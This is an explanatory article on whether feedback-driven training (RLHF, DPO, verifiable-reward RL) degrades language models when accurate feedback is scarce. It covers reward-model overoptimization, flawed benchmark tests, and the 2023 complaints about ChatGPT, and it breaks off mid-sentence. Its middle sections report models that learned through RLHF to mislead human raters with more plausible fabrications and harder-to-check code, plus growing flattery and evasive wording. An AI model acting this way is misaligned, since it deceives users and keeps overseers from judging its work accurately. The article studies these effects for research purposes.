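# Whether feedback-driven training can degrade a model when good feedback is scarce

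## How feedback training works and what the claim says

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. During pretraining, it learns to continue an enormous body of writing, most of it from the internet. It can then produce fluent text on almost any subject, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and much of this training uses feedback. The model answers a prompt, a person or a program judges the answer, and the developer updates the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make answers like those that scored well more likely.

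Feedback-driven training made chatbots usable, but some people suspect that a model gets worse if this training continues without enough accurate feedback. Whether this can happen depends on where feedback enters the process and how much training it has to guide.

### From pretrained model to assistant

Pretraining teaches a model the statistics of text, but the user of an assistant wants something done. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. For many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula. The paper's example is humour, since people easily recognise a funny answer but struggle to state a criterion that a computer could score.

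Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, avoids the difficulty by estimating the goal from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

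Next, the contractors saw four to nine answers from the company's models for each of about 33,000 prompts and ranked the answers from best to worst. This method collects data efficiently because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

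$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of this expression over all the pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score has no natural zero and doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer in a pair is often not correct, just better than the other one. The reward model also misjudges a fair share of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen contractors' choices, compared with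 72.4% for the contractors whose data they had learned from. The first figure is not far below the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels. During this step, the contractors' preferences affect the language model only through the reward model's estimate of them.

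Since the estimate is imperfect, developers do not let the model chase it without limit. Lambert gives the standard objective as expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before the reinforcement learning began, and the last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the copy. The divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers that the frozen copy would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

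A weaker penalty for departing from the reference model makes errors in the reward model's score more damaging. The model that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so errors in the score have an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's probability relative to the alternatives is about seven times too high when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times too high when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution but moves in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

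Feedback training works when the feedback is decent. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, using $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ as an answer's score.

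Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved model's answers, fitting a new reward model, and training again. Meta did this for Llama 2, whose data collection had 14 stages, according to Lambert. This repetition is where the model could degrade over time, because each round requires either collecting new judgements or reusing old ones.

### Rewards from answer keys and tests

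Developers often don't need a reward model for mathematics and programming, because they can check a final answer against an answer key or run a program against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of such a check as the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A common algorithm for this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others in the group. As Lambert writes it, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ is

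$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts at a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25, and each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes no reward signal.

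Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of about +2.6. This is useful when the model has just solved a hard problem for the first time, but harmful if the answer key is mistaken and the lone "right" answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to drop the division. Lambert notes that rare successes on hard problems then count for less.

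RLVR often omits the KL penalty too. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn it off entirely. A developer might understandably trust an answer key more than a reward model, but that trust is justified only to the extent that the key is accurate.

### The suspicion of 2023

The popular form of the claim predates most of the research on it. In the first half of 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the service had got worse. They blamed its sudden popularity or cost-cutting by OpenAI, and according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, some thought that user feedback had degraded the model. In May, an OpenAI engineer, Logan Kilpatrick, denied that the underlying models had changed without an announcement.

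That July a team from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found that answers to the same prompts had changed, several of them for the worse. The paper did not establish a cause. Co-author Matei Zaharia wrote on Twitter that RLHF might be "hitting a wall", but conceded that the cause could be bugs, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT’s accuracy has gotten worse, study shows*. His co-author James Zou told Fortune (2023) that tuning a model for some tasks can hurt it on others. In a talk on the study, Fiddler AI's *How is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Zou named RLHF as one possible source of the changes, along with architectural updates and fine-tuning. He said it was "very difficult to say" whether the models had declined overall, in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

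Zou's remark about user feedback came later and concerned a different complaint. It first appeared in Business Insider's *ChatGPT's been acting weird* (15 February 2024), an article about users who found ChatGPT "lazy". Zou said that such systems continuously receive feedback from millions of users, which he called "one big source of potential changes in the model". He did not say that feedback was scarce, and his description suggests it was plentiful. He also named a second possible cause, OpenAI's efforts to make the model safer, and cited his own group's experiments on open models, in which safety tuning left the models less willing to answer some questions. His remark supports the idea that feedback can change a model, but it is not evidence that a lack of good feedback had damaged GPT-4. Zou was also judging from outside OpenAI and offered his explanation only as a possibility.

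### The claim, stated exactly

Stated more carefully, the claim is that if a developer keeps updating a model's weights with feedback on its outputs, and that feedback is too scarce, too inaccurate or too old, the model ends up worse than it was before those updates.

The claim applies only to a model that is still being updated. A shortage of good feedback cannot degrade a model whose weights stay fixed. Its knowledge goes out of date, but its abilities stay the same. A developer who runs out of good comparisons can stop training and keep the current model. Harm can occur only if the developer keeps training despite the shortage or without noticing it.

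The claim also requires that training on poor feedback leave the model worse than it was before the training. This is stronger than saying that poor feedback gives a worse result than good feedback would have, which is nearly always true and which hardly anyone disputes.

People also use "worse" to describe five different outcomes. In the mildest, the model stops improving, perhaps because GRPO keeps sampling groups of answers that all get the same score. This isn't degradation, because the model still performs as well as it did before.

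The most direct form of the claim is that a model may get worse at the task it is trained on. For example, a model trained to write better summaries writes worse ones while its reward rises, and independent judges of the summaries can detect the decline.

Other abilities can also get worse while the trained one improves. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on several tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates. They treated the loss as a side effect of the procedure and did not trace it to a shortage of feedback, so a similar drop in a newer model would not by itself show that feedback was scarce.

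Sometimes a model's default behaviour changes but its capability does not. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew this distinction in response to the 2023 study. They define capability as what a model can do given the right prompt, and behaviour as what it does with a particular prompt. A model that starts to refuse a request or give shorter replies may still have the skill, and a differently worded prompt may bring it out, though users still have good reason to complain.

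Lastly, users' opinion of a model may change even when the model has not. The clearest possible example is ambiguous. In December 2023, amid the complaints about laziness, the ChatGPT account stated that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, in a post that Slashdot reproduced from The Guardian. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) attributes the statement to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the statement was accurate, no update after that date caused the complaints. But many of them could have been reactions to whatever OpenAI released on or before 11 November, and the company later shipped a fix, which it is unlikely to have done if users had only imagined the problem.

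"Shortage" also needs a careful definition, because feedback can run short in volume, accuracy or freshness. Casper and colleagues surveyed the limits of RLHF in 2023, and Chaudhari and colleagues single out volume. A reward model trained on few comparisons must extrapolate to everything else, and it assigns wrong scores to inputs unlike its training data. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, though a large collection at the time, were a tiny sample of what people might ask.

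Collecting more feedback does not always make it more accurate. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. Lambert lists several systematic biases that are common in human judgements, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's own views. A model trained on ten million ratings that share such a bias will learn it very thoroughly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when ChatGPT became overly flattering in the spring of 2025, OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which it had in abundance.

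Freshness is how well the feedback matches the current model. A reward model trained on comparisons of an early model's answers learns to tell that model's good answers from its bad ones. Once training has removed the old mistakes, the new answers differ in ways those comparisons didn't cover. Developers therefore try to collect judgements on the output of the current model or a close relative. Lambert considers this important for RLHF, though he admits the public evidence for it is thin. An answer key stays correct whichever model attempts the problems, but the problems become too easy as the model improves. A developer who wants further progress then has to find harder ones whose answers somebody can still check.

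## Why accurate feedback becomes harder to obtain

Feedback is plentiful by volume, although the claim presupposes a shortage. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer each week, OpenAI would receive a million ratings a week, about 30 times the number of prompts its contractors covered for InstructGPT.

Most user ratings record whether an answer pleased the user. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may not notice mistakes. A judgement on a proof, a contract or a change to a large program is much more useful if it comes from someone who could have done the work and has time to check it. The supply of those judgements depends on how many qualified people there are, what they charge and how long each check takes.

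### The price of a judgement

Pay varies widely with the skill required. The Kenyan workers whose labelling helped make ChatGPT less toxic earned less than $2 an hour, according to Fortune (2024). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers $1 to write a short summary of a medical abstract, or about $15 an hour by their own estimate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people who checked a model's answers about a long text $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. These evaluators used the full three minutes allowed for each answer, so they earned between $30 and $60 an hour. Students who judged computer programs could earn $9 for ten minutes' work.

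None of these people were leading specialists, and prices for specialists are harder to find. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with comparisons delivered in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. The buyer can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model.

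His account also gives the best evidence that supply is tight. Vendors can organise only a limited number of qualified people, they favour large or famous customers, and buyers must book work on mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Booking this early makes it harder to get fresh feedback, because a team whose new model is late can't easily postpone the raters and may end up paying for judgements on a version it already distrusts.

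Total spending on data labelling has grown quickly. Fortune named human feedback as a significant source of rising labelling costs in 2024. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that the labelling company Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. That forecast covers all of the company's customers. Rising sales don't prove that good feedback is scarce, since laboratories could be buying more of it, paying more for each judgement, or both.

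### Why a better model is harder to rate

Part of the difficulty comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a rater compares two independent answers. The chance that exactly one of them is correct is

$$2p(1-p)$$

At an accuracy of $p = 0.5$, half of all pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. At $p = 0.95$ the share is 9.5%, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 2%. A rater can still prefer the clearer of two correct answers, but that choice provides no information about correctness. A developer teaching the model to be correct therefore needs about five times as many comparisons at 95% accuracy as at 50%.

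Raters' mistakes also matter more as the model improves. If a rater catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones, 94% of the rejections are correct when half of the model's answers are wrong. With the same error rates, only 46% are correct when one answer in twenty is wrong. If the remaining mistakes are also subtler and the rater catches only 40% of them, that falls to 30%, so most of the answers penalized in training are good ones.

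The mistakes that remain after training will probably be subtler, because feedback removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. The share of errors that raters overlook can therefore rise even if the model does not learn to hide them. If raters also reward a confident tone or a neat argument whether or not the answer is right, training can make wrong answers more convincing, so that raters judge the new model's answers less accurately than they judged the old model's.

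### An experiment on misled raters

Wen and colleagues measured this last effect with real people. They chose two tasks where they could establish the truth without relying on the raters, and compared each model's answers before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models in separate runs. They fitted one reward model to human verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies.

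The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, but the reward during training depended only on the two easiest, because human raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder.

In the evaluation, 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. They could consult the passage but had far too little time to read it all. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

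In all three training set-ups, the model's correctness barely changed, but raters approved more answers and made more mistakes. The last column below counts the wrong answers that raters approved, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
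|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The rate rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The students also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem.

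The raters' comments show how RLHF changed the model's mistakes. Before RLHF, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and it might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After RLHF, its fabrications were more plausible and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions after RLHF, so the students had trouble following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, its incorrect program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests for that problem. The earlier model's program was also incorrect and often failed the rater's first test, but it passed 58.3% of the APPS tests.

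### The dispute over the result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since weakened part of this evidence. They inspected the code and found that the training software cut the QuALITY passages to 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage. The trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It could still learn which arguments earned a high score, even though it had no way to learn which answer was right.

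Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed the passages again but kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose.

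Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, reran only one of the original study's three set-ups, and did not repeat the study with human raters. They showed that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were too long for the model's input, and that a cap on output length could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not test how much either affected the results. They also accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The original researchers told them that the study limited information by design, because real evaluators often work without full information.

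That defence is partly reasonable, because accurate feedback is scarce when the judge can't check the source. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice without mentioning the missing passages, and a competent developer would try to avoid training on questions that the model can't answer. The two sets of results are consistent if read as a comparison between informed and uninformed judges. RLHF made the model much better at the task when the judge was informed, but did little for its accuracy when the judge was not. The size of the effect on human raters in a sound set-up remains unknown.

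*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related pattern using a different measure. It compares a model before and after RLHF and reports that the share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracks: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. This supports the idea that answers can become more satisfying while becoming less honest. However, the comparison concerns how the model wrote, so it does not replicate the rise in raters' errors.

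### Agreement among raters

InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of cases. A developer can settle such disagreements by majority vote, but a vote does not correct mistakes that most raters share.

The programming data collected by Wen and colleagues suggest that raters do share mistakes. Two people's ratings of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between human ratings and actual correctness was lower, at 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the raters' judgements had in common, the correlation between two raters would be about

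$$0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 0.24$$

The observed figure is far higher, so something other than correctness must have influenced the raters in the same way. A likely cause is their habit of running a few simple tests, since a program's success on the two easiest APPS tests correlated at 0.59 with human ratings.

A developer also can't be certain that a paid human judgement came from a human. In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study, and it was right 99% of the time on held-out examples. Of the 46 new summaries, submitted by 44 workers, the classifier labelled 21 (46%) as machine-written. The count fell to 15 (33%) when they included only summaries to which the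 classifier assigned at least a 98% probability of being machine-written.

Keystroke records supported the estimate. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labelled all of them human. Another 13 contained pasted text but shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled 10 of those synthetic. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate ran from 20% to 45%. The task also made using a chatbot unusually tempting, because summarising is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so a smaller share of raters may cheat on comparisons. If raters do cheat, the developer would unknowingly be collecting AI judgements as human feedback.

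### Automatic tests have faults too

Using tests and answer keys avoids the problem of human graders getting tired or secretly using chatbots, but people have to write them, and two audits by OpenAI show how hard that is. Both audits examined benchmarks, which are sets of problems for measuring models, not training them. We therefore can't infer from the error rates below how many faults there are in the private problems that laboratories use for RLVR.

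SWE-bench gives a model a reported bug from an open-source Python project and checks the model's fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for the actual fix. OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained even after this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably.

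The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details a correct solution need not have. In one example, the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One such task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

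The audit targeted problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But hard problems are also where a reward would be most useful for further training. As models master the sound problems, a growing share of the remaining failures comes from the broken ones. Some models passed broken problems too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on its knowledge of the software's release notes. Such a test rewards a model for remembering the official fix and penalises one that finds a different solution.

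OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are again too strict, while others check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The problem extends beyond programming, as BIRD, a dataset of database questions, also contains wrong answers.

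### Ways to enlarge the supply

One can reasonably argue that these problems are temporary or at least manageable. Lambert notes that people and models both find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Programs can make some comparisons with almost no effort, such as by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or by checking whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as the prompt required. Once someone has written a sound problem and a sound check, a developer can use them on millions of attempts.

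The work then shifts to writing the problems. Zhu and Kang point out that reinforcement learning for reasoning needs high-quality data with verifiable answers, which often requires experts. This still takes less expert work than judging each attempt. A written scoring rubric applies the same idea to work that has no single right answer. A specialist lists what a good medical report or legal memo must contain, and less specialised raters, or a model, score many answers against the list. A rubric can make raters more consistent, but it won't cover mistakes its author didn't foresee.

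Models can also help people find errors. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks, and AI agents examined them by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each suspect task and found 249 broken ones. Their judgements matched the fault categories from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers identified as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

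This result supports the optimists, because models did much of the searching and OpenAI says such flaws were previously too costly to find at scale. But it is incomplete, because the engineers looked only at tasks the filter had already flagged, so their review could not show what the filter had missed elsewhere. OpenAI had the engineers form their own opinions before they read the automatic analysis, which is a sensible precaution if a fluent argument can sway a reviewer. Wen and colleagues list other forms of help, including written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models, but note that most studies of them did not use subtle, misleading errors, which are the kind raters most need help with.

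Opinions on everyday answers are plentiful, and so are verdicts on problems with a short answer or a decisive test, provided the answer key or test is correct. Careful expert judgements of long, specialised or open-ended work are scarce, especially for the newest models, whose remaining mistakes take longest to find.

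## Reward models trained on too few or mistaken comparisons

A developer who can't get enough careful judgements can still fit a reward model to whatever comparisons are available and train the language model against it. Tracking the true quality of the answers during training is hard, because it requires a steady supply of the same scarce judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

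### An experiment with a simulated rater

Gao and colleagues took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters each. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

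They compared two kinds of optimization. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm changed the language model's weights as it had for InstructGPT, but without a KL penalty in most runs. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the weights alone, so it isn't training, but choosing among more answers moves the output further from what the model would normally write. The KL divergence has an exact formula:

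$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is zero for a single answer, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a pothole. The gold model scored that slightly above the sponge, so it clearly makes mistakes too. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

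### How quality rises and falls

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how much quality improves as the model first moves away from its starting point, and $b$ measures how quickly the improvement wears off.

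The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near that point, but the alternatives they tried predicted the later results less well or needed an extra constant. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain.

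Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If optimization raises the proxy score by $s$, the expected rise in true quality is

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls.

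Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will give higher scores for length, and optimization will lengthen answers well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which fits this explanation if they extrapolate better. The size of the language model mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

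A model that has passed its peak may still be better than it was before training, so a decline alone doesn't show that training on poor feedback leaves a model worse off. But both formulas eventually fall below zero, and the developer couldn't tell from the proxy score when that happens.

### How many comparisons are enough

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train it. More comparisons produced higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

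They also trained proxies of other sizes on small datasets. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that gives each answer a 50% chance of winning has an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones, since four passes through the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged.

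The threshold of 2,000 isn't a general rule. Larger proxies didn't cross it noticeably earlier. That finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues thought it might be peculiar to their set-up. Their labels also had no random errors, and their proxies came from the GPT-3 family, which is now old.

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the model it is built from. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. When they started from Google's Gemma 2B, the larger set raised accuracy on unseen comparisons from 68.8% to 72.1%. When they started from the newer Gemma 2 model of similar size, accuracy reached 74.5% with only 40,000 comparisons. Better pretraining can therefore make up for a lot of missing feedback, at least on this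 measure.

An example with invented numbers shows why a shortage of good feedback can degrade a model as well as slow its progress. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling first with a good reward model, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, and then with a poorer one, where $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$.

| Distance $d$ | Answers sampled | Gain with the good reward model | Gain with the poorer one |
|---|---|---|---|
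| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | −1.20 |

With the good reward model, quality peaks at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1.0. With the poorer one, it peaks at $d = 1$ with a gain of only 0.4, returns to its starting level by $d = 2$, and falls below that level with further optimization. A developer who reuses settings from an earlier project with better data could easily optimize too far. With best-of-n sampling, the remedy is to sample fewer answers. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the developer would have to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

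### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, the constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

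Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further away. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest. This was within a single pass through the data, so repeated examples can't be the cause. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine its exact shape.

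Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an under-constrained training objective. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison, so many models fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that have become more likely to give poor answers that no rater saw.

The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics were also unreliable measures of quality. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting the recorded preferences had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries, so a developer needs to judge the output separately to notice the decline.

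### Mistakes at random

Human raters also pick the wrong answer by accident. Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and an unrelated mistake flips a share $e$ of the recorded labels. A then appears as the winner with probability

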